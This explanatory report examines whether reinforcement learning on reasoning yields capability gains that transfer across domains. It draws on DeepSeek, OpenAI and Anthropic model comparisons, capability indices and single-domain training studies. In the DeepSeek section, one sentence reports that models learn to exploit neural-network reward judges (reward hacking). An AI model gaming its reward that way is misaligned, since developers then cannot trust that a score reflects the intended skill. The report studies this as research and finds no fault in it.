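# Cross-domain capability jumps from reinforcement learning on reasoning

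## Reasoning training and the measures used to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Since late 2024 they have added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct final results after it writes out a long chain of reasoning. Scores in mathematics, programming, science and computer-based work then rose together.

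Scores can rise in several domains at once, called joint gain, for two reasons. Training in one domain may improve results in another that the training left out, which is called transfer, or developers may have trained their models in all the domains that improved. Outsiders struggle to tell which happened because companies publish scores far more readily than lists of training data. The difference matters for safety testing because, if skill transfers widely, a model trained only on mathematics and code could become more useful for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

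### From predicting text to solving problems

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured on text held out from training. A lower loss means better predictions. For example, the loss is 1.39 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it always gives it a probability of one half.

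*Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) summarizes the finding that loss falls predictably, as a power law, when developers add parameters, data or computation. Loss is therefore useful for planning, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can solve a given problem. A single wrong minus sign can make an algebra solution incorrect while barely changing the average loss over thousands of tokens.

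Reasoning training directly targets the answer. OpenAI introduced it to the public with o1, released in preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that improved the model's use of its chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. It reported scores far above the earlier GPT-4o's. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm and hid the raw chains from users. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) noted that outside researchers could count the hidden tokens but not read them.

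In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. At its core, the model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program checks each final answer, and the algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

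Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the group average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. These values determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small and penalize the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

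Because each attempt's reward is compared with the average, its effect on training depends on how hard the problem is for that model. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success is only 0.125 above the average and the one failure is 0.875 below it, so the failure has seven times the weight of any single success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the problem provides no training signal. Reasoning training therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the all-failures case a critical challenge and describes a later method, DAPO, that discards such problems. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation because that division biases training.

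DeepSeek ran this loop with 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program could compute them by checking whether a mathematics answer matched the known one or whether code passed a set of tests. The model also had to meet a smaller formatting requirement, which was to put its reasoning between markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges, a failure called reward hacking.

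The reward did not grade the reasoning itself, yet during training the model wrote longer chains of reasoning and began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that gain came from allowing longer attempts. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

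The choice of training problems matters as much as the algorithm when judging whether capabilities transfer. DeepSeek trained this first model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic together, so transfer isn't needed to explain a joint gain across the three. DeepSeek also found R1-Zero limited at writing and open-ended questions, and attributed this to the narrow training. The released model, R1, went through extra stages on general tasks, with neural networks judging helpfulness and safety. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is still harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

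### More computation at the time of answering

Reasoning training arrived alongside greater use of test-time computation, and the two are easy to confuse. With test-time computation, developers leave a model's parameters unchanged and use more computation on each answer, through longer chains of reasoning, repeated attempts or a search among candidate solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) studied this separately a month before o1. On problems where a small model already had some success, the extra computation could make it outperform a model 14 times larger.

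Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a problem. A model with a 25% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Pass@N is the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. It is only useful in practice if something can pick out the right attempt. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra training in programming on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, allowing 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points with a strategy for selecting submissions, while random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without a selection strategy, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

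Thinking budgets have a similar effect. In data that the research group Epoch AI published with *Interpreting ECI*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on a mock version of the AIME without extended thinking. With budgets of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, it scored 47%, 53% and 58%.

A higher score for a new model can reflect better training, more test-time compute or both. The two also interact, because training makes long chains of reasoning useful. On the AIME, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while it raised o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise, so even o1's single attempts used a lot of compute. A fair estimate of training's contribution has to hold test-time compute fixed, and few published comparisons do this.

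### Benchmarks, baselines, horizons and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, since nobody can test a system on every input it will meet and a sample has to represent the rest. It adds that a benchmark also becomes a target for optimization. Reasoning training makes this problem worse, because a task that a program can grade can also be used for training. *Time horizon limitations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concludes that a gradable test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability.

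Many newer benchmarks use agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, running commands, editing files or sending messages, and reacts to the results. The length of these tasks is hard to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the only two that mattered were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, because no others changed anything outside the run. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80, so a long run may reflect errors rather than difficulty.

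METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Testers time skilled professionals who are paid to do the tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks, fit an S-shaped curve of its success rate against human time, and find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. By this method, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

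The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) defines the horizon at success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes about half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can run unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people. The success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks near that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Estimates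 can be very uncertain, as with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. In May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

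A result also needs a baseline to compare it with. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields 25%. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. o1 scored higher than they did, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. The baseline can also be people using an older model. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours. An employer's standard can be even harder to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for employees.

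Baselines matter most near a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A framework might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. No test measures this directly, so evaluators have to decide which score on which test, against which baseline, would count as reaching the threshold.

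### How a capability index works

Scores from different tests do not share a unit, and a capability index is an attempt to supply one. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the item and a its discrimination, or how sharply it separates those just above its difficulty from those just below. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Take a = 1 and raise ability from 1 to 2:

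| Item difficulty b | P at θ = 1 | P at θ = 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

The same gain in ability raises the score modestly on the easy item, sharply on the middle one and barely at all on the hard one. If the three items stood for three domains, a reader of the raw scores might conclude that the model had jumped in one domain and stalled in another.

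*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The fit is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If models that took two benchmarks score 80% on the first and 20% on the second, the second must be harder, and a model that took only the second can still be placed on the common scale. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

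The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public, regularly updated version, and its highest score has risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training computation. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has an internal counterpart called AECI.

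How much a benchmark score rises as a model improves depends on the benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard tend to have steep slopes like ARC-AGI's. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability but can't detect differences outside it.

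The same distortion appears in the scores of real models. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, o3-mini at medium effort, GPT-5 mini at high effort and GPT-5 at high effort have index values of 138.6, 144.1 and 149.6, about 5.5 points apart. They scored 64%, 87% and 91% on the mock AIME, and 8%, 20% and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. The second 5.5-point step added only 4 percentage points on the mock AIME, where little room for improvement remained.

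METR's time horizon has the same mathematical form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The two measures correlate fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched ECI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

An index of this kind rests on the assumption that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index also doesn't show why a model got its score. A model trained on ten domains separately could have the same ECI as one whose training in mathematics carried over to the other nine.

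Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity also can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than everything else over the years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to rise at the overall pace of the general index. The separate indices can still show that one family of models is unusually strong at mathematics, or that a domain made a one-off jump.

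Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, so that in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI ability is linear in the way that degrees Celsius are. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten where a friend gets four is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. This objection to comparing distances is sound. The equal steps of ECI come from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve, with the scale stretched to match, could fit the same scores. That change would preserve the ranking of models but might invalidate a claim that one model's jump was twice the size of another's.

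## Comparisons of released models before and after reasoning training

The simplest way to look for the effect of reasoning training is to compare the scores of two models built from the same pretrained network, only one of which received that training. DeepSeek has said which network its models share, but outsiders have to infer this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### DeepSeek's models, which share a known base

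DeepSeek pretrained a network called V3-Base and built several models on it. V3, released in December 2024, is an ordinary chat model. R1-Zero is V3-Base further trained only with reinforcement learning. R1, the finished product, went through additional training stages. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all of these models.

| What the test covers | Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
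| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese competition mathematics | CNMO 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Programming puzzles | LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Programming contests | Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Repairing real software | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
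| Editing code in several languages | Aider Polyglot | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Following format instructions | IF-Eval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Mathematics, programming and science all rose from V3 to R1, but by very different amounts. Percentage points are a poor way to compare them, since a test's difficulty and its slope both affect how far a score moves. The logistic formula behind capability indices removes the first of those problems. Rearranged, it reads

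ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b),

so a gain in ability of Δθ raises the left-hand side, called the log-odds, by a × Δθ however hard the test is. From V3 to R1 the log-odds rose by 1.81 on the AIME, 1.23 on LiveCodeBench, 0.55 on GPQA Diamond and 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified. For one gain in general ability to explain both ends of that list, the AIME would need a slope about six times as steep as that of SWE-bench Verified.

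DeepSeek offers a simpler explanation, which is that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run and slow the training loop. It says R1 therefore made no huge improvement over V3 on these tasks. From V3 to R1, the rating on contest programming, which DeepSeek did train on, rose by 895 points. If practice at one kind of programming carried over strongly to another, the SWE-bench Verified score should have risen more.

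R1-Zero started from V3-Base, not V3, and was never trained on example answers that show how to follow instructions. Its low score on IF-Eval (46.6%) therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning removed an ability the model once had. Its low score on Aider Polyglot (12.2%) probably has the same cause, because DeepSeek ran that test in a mode that requires edits in a strict format.

The intermediate versions of R1 are more informative. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of conversational worked examples to produce Dev1, then ran reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning to produce Dev2. From Dev1 to Dev2, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, GPQA Diamond from 66.1% to 70.7%, and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 74.1% to 83.8%. SWE-bench Verified gained 5 points despite little software-engineering training, so some transfer between kinds of programming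 is likely. IF-Eval barely changed, and ArenaHard, another test of open-ended requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

Performance on open-ended requests improved later, when DeepSeek added general requests to its last stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Aider Polyglot score had made its biggest jump one stage earlier, from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek credits partly to the code-engineering data it added then. Much of the improvement across domains from V3-Base to R1 came in separate stages, each of which added training on the kind of task that improved.

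Science is the best candidate for transfer. DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's rewards as covering mathematics, coding and logic, but the model scored 75.8% on questions about biology, physics and chemistry. However, a program can check multiple-choice science answers as easily as mathematics answers, so the model could have been trained on science questions too. DeepSeek attributes R1's better results on knowledge tests mainly to STEM questions, and says large-scale reinforcement learning brought significant gains on them. This is equally consistent with training on science questions and with transfer from mathematics. The extra training stages after R1-Zero didn't help on the science questions, since R1 scored about four points lower.

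The size of the jump also depends on which "before" model is used. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME over its own starting point, but it ended only 39 points above V3. V3 had a head start because, as Epoch AI notes, DeepSeek had partly distilled it from an earlier R1-type model, training it on that model's outputs. V3-Base isn't a clean baseline either, because DeepSeek trained it on web pages and e-books with a lot of mathematics and code, and found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

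### OpenAI's models, from GPT-4o to o3

Epoch AI treats GPT-4o as the likely predecessor of o1. It also considers GPT-4o a plausible but more speculative base for o3, which OpenAI may have built on the later GPT-4.1 instead. The scores below come from a collection Epoch AI assembled in 2025. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and shown in the fourth column, is a useful addition because OpenAI probably gave it more training computation than the others but no comparable reasoning training.

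| What the test covers | Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath | 0% | 9% | 10% | – |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% | 82% | 69% |
| Editing code in several languages | Aider Polyglot | 18% | 62% | 80% | 45% |
| Common sense | SimpleBench | 18% | 40% | 53% | 35% |
| Physics in pictures | VPCT | 40% | 37% | 52% | 45% |

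The GPT-4o column shows scores for the November 2024 version, except on SimpleBench, where it shows the August version's score. Where Epoch AI lists results for several settings of o1 or o3, the table shows the best one.

o1 made large gains over GPT-4o in science and code, a pattern similar to DeepSeek's. The exception is VPCT, which tests predictions of what will happen in simple physical scenes. o1 did no better than GPT-4o on it, and GPT-4.5 beat both. o3 then gained 15 points over o1 on VPCT but only one on FrontierMath, so successive rounds of training did not improve performance in the same domains each time.

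SWE-bench Verified is the closest of these tests to agentic work, but it is only a rough proxy. DeepSeek ran it with the Agentless framework, which takes the model through set steps instead of letting it choose its own actions. *DeepSeek-R1* lists scores of 38.8% for GPT-4o and 48.9% for o1 on this test, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 79.2% for o1 on the AIME. Measured in log-odds, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 is almost nine times as large on the AIME. The paper takes o1's figures from OpenAI's reports, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions, but it would take a large difference in conditions to explain that gap.

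Choosing a baseline is also difficult here because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name. On Aider Polyglot, GPT-4o scored 18.2% in its November 2024 version, 27.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% in March 2025, though none of these versions was a reasoning model. The March version had closed 27 of the 44 points between the November version and o1. The scores are consistent with OpenAI having trained GPT-4o on o1's outputs, much as DeepSeek did with V3, and also with ordinary improvements in fine-tuning.

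### How much pretraining the gain was worth

To put a size on the step from GPT-4o to o1, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score. The answer is called the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's analysts took OpenAI's GPT models, for which they had scores and estimates of pretraining computation, and fitted an S-shaped curve f that predicts score from computation. They read off the computation at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the amount that GPT-4o used:

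compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(o1's score) / GPT-4o's pretraining computation.

The result on GPQA Diamond was about 9. The actual increase in training computation was far smaller, since Epoch AI thinks a reasoning model of this generation most likely took less than 20% more than its counterpart.

The figure is sensitive to the steepness of the fitted curve. As a rough illustration, suppose a plain logistic curve in the logarithm of computation passes through GPT-4o's 48% and reaches o1's 77% at nine times the computation. If the curve were 20% shallower, it would reach 77% at about 16 times the computation, and if it were 20% steeper, at about 6 times. Epoch AI had few models from which to estimate the slope, and it warns that contaminated test data may have distorted some scores.

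A known bias would also lead Epoch AI to underestimate the gain from reasoning. The later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more computation, so a curve based on computation alone overstates the effect of computation.

The gain also varies by test. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It found values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate around 10. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The factor of nine therefore applies to one science test and can't be used as a general conversion rate between reasoning training and pretraining.

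Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without extended thinking, so the same data roughly separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. Epoch AI divided the gain with thinking by the gain without it and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold for each. The half assigned to training still includes some extra computation at answering time, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

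### Models with equal pretraining loss

Epoch AI had to estimate what pretraining contributes from a few points on a curve. Pretraining loss is a more direct measurement, but the leading companies kept theirs private until late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues for using them to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve and argues that loss misses what happens in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed press account, reports the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

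| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A second account, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), has the same AECI scores for the four OpenAI models. "Claude 3.6" is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two companies' losses are not comparable because OpenAI measured its models on held-out data from its own codebase, which Anthropic doesn't have (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

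At equal loss, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, and o3 scored another 6.5 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3, even though its loss is 0.026 lower. That gap in loss represents more than a year of pretraining progress on the trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted, in which OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, a smaller gain than o1 made with no improvement in loss.

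OpenAI could in principle have put GPT-4.5 through the same training as o3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains why it didn't. Scaling up the later stages of training takes high-quality data, which take time to collect, and a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large new model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. The contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3 therefore compares putting effort into a larger model with putting it into reasoning training. It doesn't suggest that a lower loss is useless to a model that later gets reasoning training.

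The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 support Epoch AI's pairing of the two models, since a shared pretrained network would give them the same loss. This isn't proof, because two different networks can happen to predict text equally well. o3's loss is close enough to GPT-4o's that both of Epoch AI's guesses about o3's origin remain open.

Small differences on the index are less reliable than large ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the public ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as precise, the 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 could be noise, but the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is too large for noise to explain.

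The matched-loss comparison rules out better pretraining as the main cause of o1's gain, but it doesn't separate reasoning training from everything else that happens after pretraining. o1 writes long chains of reasoning and GPT-4o does not, so their AECI scores reflect different amounts of computation per answer. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in public configurations. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best configuration presumably includes extended thinking, which its predecessors lacked. Its GPQA Diamond results in Epoch AI's data range from 66% to 80% depending on the setting.

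Other changes after pretraining can also produce a large gain in one domain, even without the long chains of reasoning used by o1 and its successors. Between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SimpleBench score rose from 28% to 41%, while the GPQA Diamond score rose only from 54% to 55%. The two versions had equal pretraining loss, and neither used extended thinking.

Another objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, which might be a poor guide to pretraining as a whole because code is a narrow sample and recent models have trained on more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured their base models' loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training. He then fitted ECI as a linear function of loss and release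 date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The choice of text made little difference, which partly answers the objection.

That is 52% of the best open-weight models' improvement over the period, which was 13.3 points a year. The rest came with lower loss. All 19 of Ivanov's models already had reasoning training, so his figure measures continuing progress after pretraining, including longer answers, rather than the one-time effect of introducing reasoning training. He also doubts that the figure carries over well to the leading closed models.

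### Transfer or training in many domains

Even at constant loss, a rise in AECI leaves open whether the training carried over from one domain to another. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a developer trains a model by an amount x_i in each domain i, and that each unit of this training raises ability in domain j by T_ij. The total gain in domain j is then

g_j = Σ_i T_ij x_i.

Transfer is the part of the gain in domain j that comes from training in other domains (the terms with i ≠ j). Comparisons of released models show the gains g_j but usually not the training amounts x_i. If the developer trained in every domain, the terms with i = j could produce any set of gains without transfer. Only gains in a domain with no training of its own (x_j = 0) can be clearly attributed to transfer.

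The leading companies probably train in most of the domains that benchmarks cover. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, among other things. 凤凰网科技 reports from his post that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. That number is for 2026 and may not apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but DeepSeek was already training on several domains at once by then.

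In some domains, reasoning models did little or no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Epoch AI compared the two across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing, a test of creative fiction. On most of the others, the gain exceeded 5 percentage points. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and text editing. In DeepSeek's results, the weak spots were software repair and following format instructions. On a Chinese test of factual recall, R1 scored 63.7%, compared with 68.0% for V3.

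Epoch AI suggests that the tasks with smaller gains are harder to train on. A program can check a mathematics answer but not the quality of a story, and companies have put far more effort into mathematics than into guessing locations from photographs. Weak handling of images may also limit gains on GeoBench. If that is right, models improve most on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, as they would if transfer were weak. However, this explanation fits the results only loosely. On VPCT, which also relies on images, reasoning models did notably better on average, even though o1 didn't. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 outscored GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing. No program can easily grade creative answers, so some of that advantage may be transfer.

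Improvement on 90% of benchmarks is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears, because benchmarks favour closed questions with checkable answers. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training works best on these questions. Gains across forty such benchmarks could come from separate practice on each type of question.

Of the domains in these comparisons, software engineering in DeepSeek's models comes closest to having almost no direct training, and its gain was small compared with the very large gain in contest programming. This evidence comes from only one test in one family of models, which did receive a little direct training in software engineering. To isolate transfer between domains, researchers have to set the amounts x_i themselves, by training a model in a single domain and testing it in the others.

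## Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others

These experiments start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers train the model on reasoning in one domain i, then measure its gain over the original model in other domains. In the notation of the previous section, the gain in domain j is T_ij x_i. Repeating the experiment with a different training domain gives another row of T values.

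Researchers control the reasoning training in these experiments but not the pretraining, which had already exposed the models to a lot of mathematics and code. The T values therefore describe the particular model tested. A model's score before reasoning training can also be misleadingly low, because a pretrained model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may reason correctly but give its answer in a form that the grading program rejects. Training on any subject can fix this, and the resulting gain looks just like a transfer of reasoning skill.

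### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems from two public collections, MATH and DeepScaler. One copy received reasoning training. Another learned by imitation, which means it practised reproducing worked solutions. The larger Qwen3-32B had written these solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer.

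| What the test covers | Benchmark | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming puzzles | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning for agents | ACPBench | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | HeadQA | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
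| Questions in conversation | CoQA | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Following format instructions | IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The two methods led to similar mathematics scores, averaging 49.8% for imitation and 53.8% for reinforcement learning over four tests. Reinforcement learning also raised scores on all eight of the study's tests outside mathematics, while imitation lowered scores on six of them. An audit of more than 20 released models showed the same contrast, though those models also differed in size, data and architecture.

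The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a low starting score inflates it. For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80% on other reasoning tests. But 87% of the summed relative gain on those tests came from ACPBench, where the model's starting score was 10.7%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15%. Imitation training raised the ACPBench score by just as much, so the original model probably had trouble giving a usable answer, and either kind of training fixed that.

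The 11-point gain on LiveCodeBench is better evidence of transfer because imitation on the same problems lowered that score. Something specific to reinforcement learning must have helped, or at least avoided that drop.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because it changes the model less. They measured how far training moved the model's internal activations along the directions in which they vary most. On mathematics, the copy trained by reinforcement learning moved 8.5 units and the imitation copy 19.2. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. On the non-reasoning tests, the two copies moved nearly the same distance (36.9 and 38.2 units) but averaged 53.2% and 21.1%. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without extended thinking, moved 113.7 units yet scored 29.0%, higher than the other imitation copy.

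### Six domains tested against each other

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They drew 3,000 problems from each domain and ran reasoning training on one domain at a time, starting from the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A seventh run used all 18,000 problems together.

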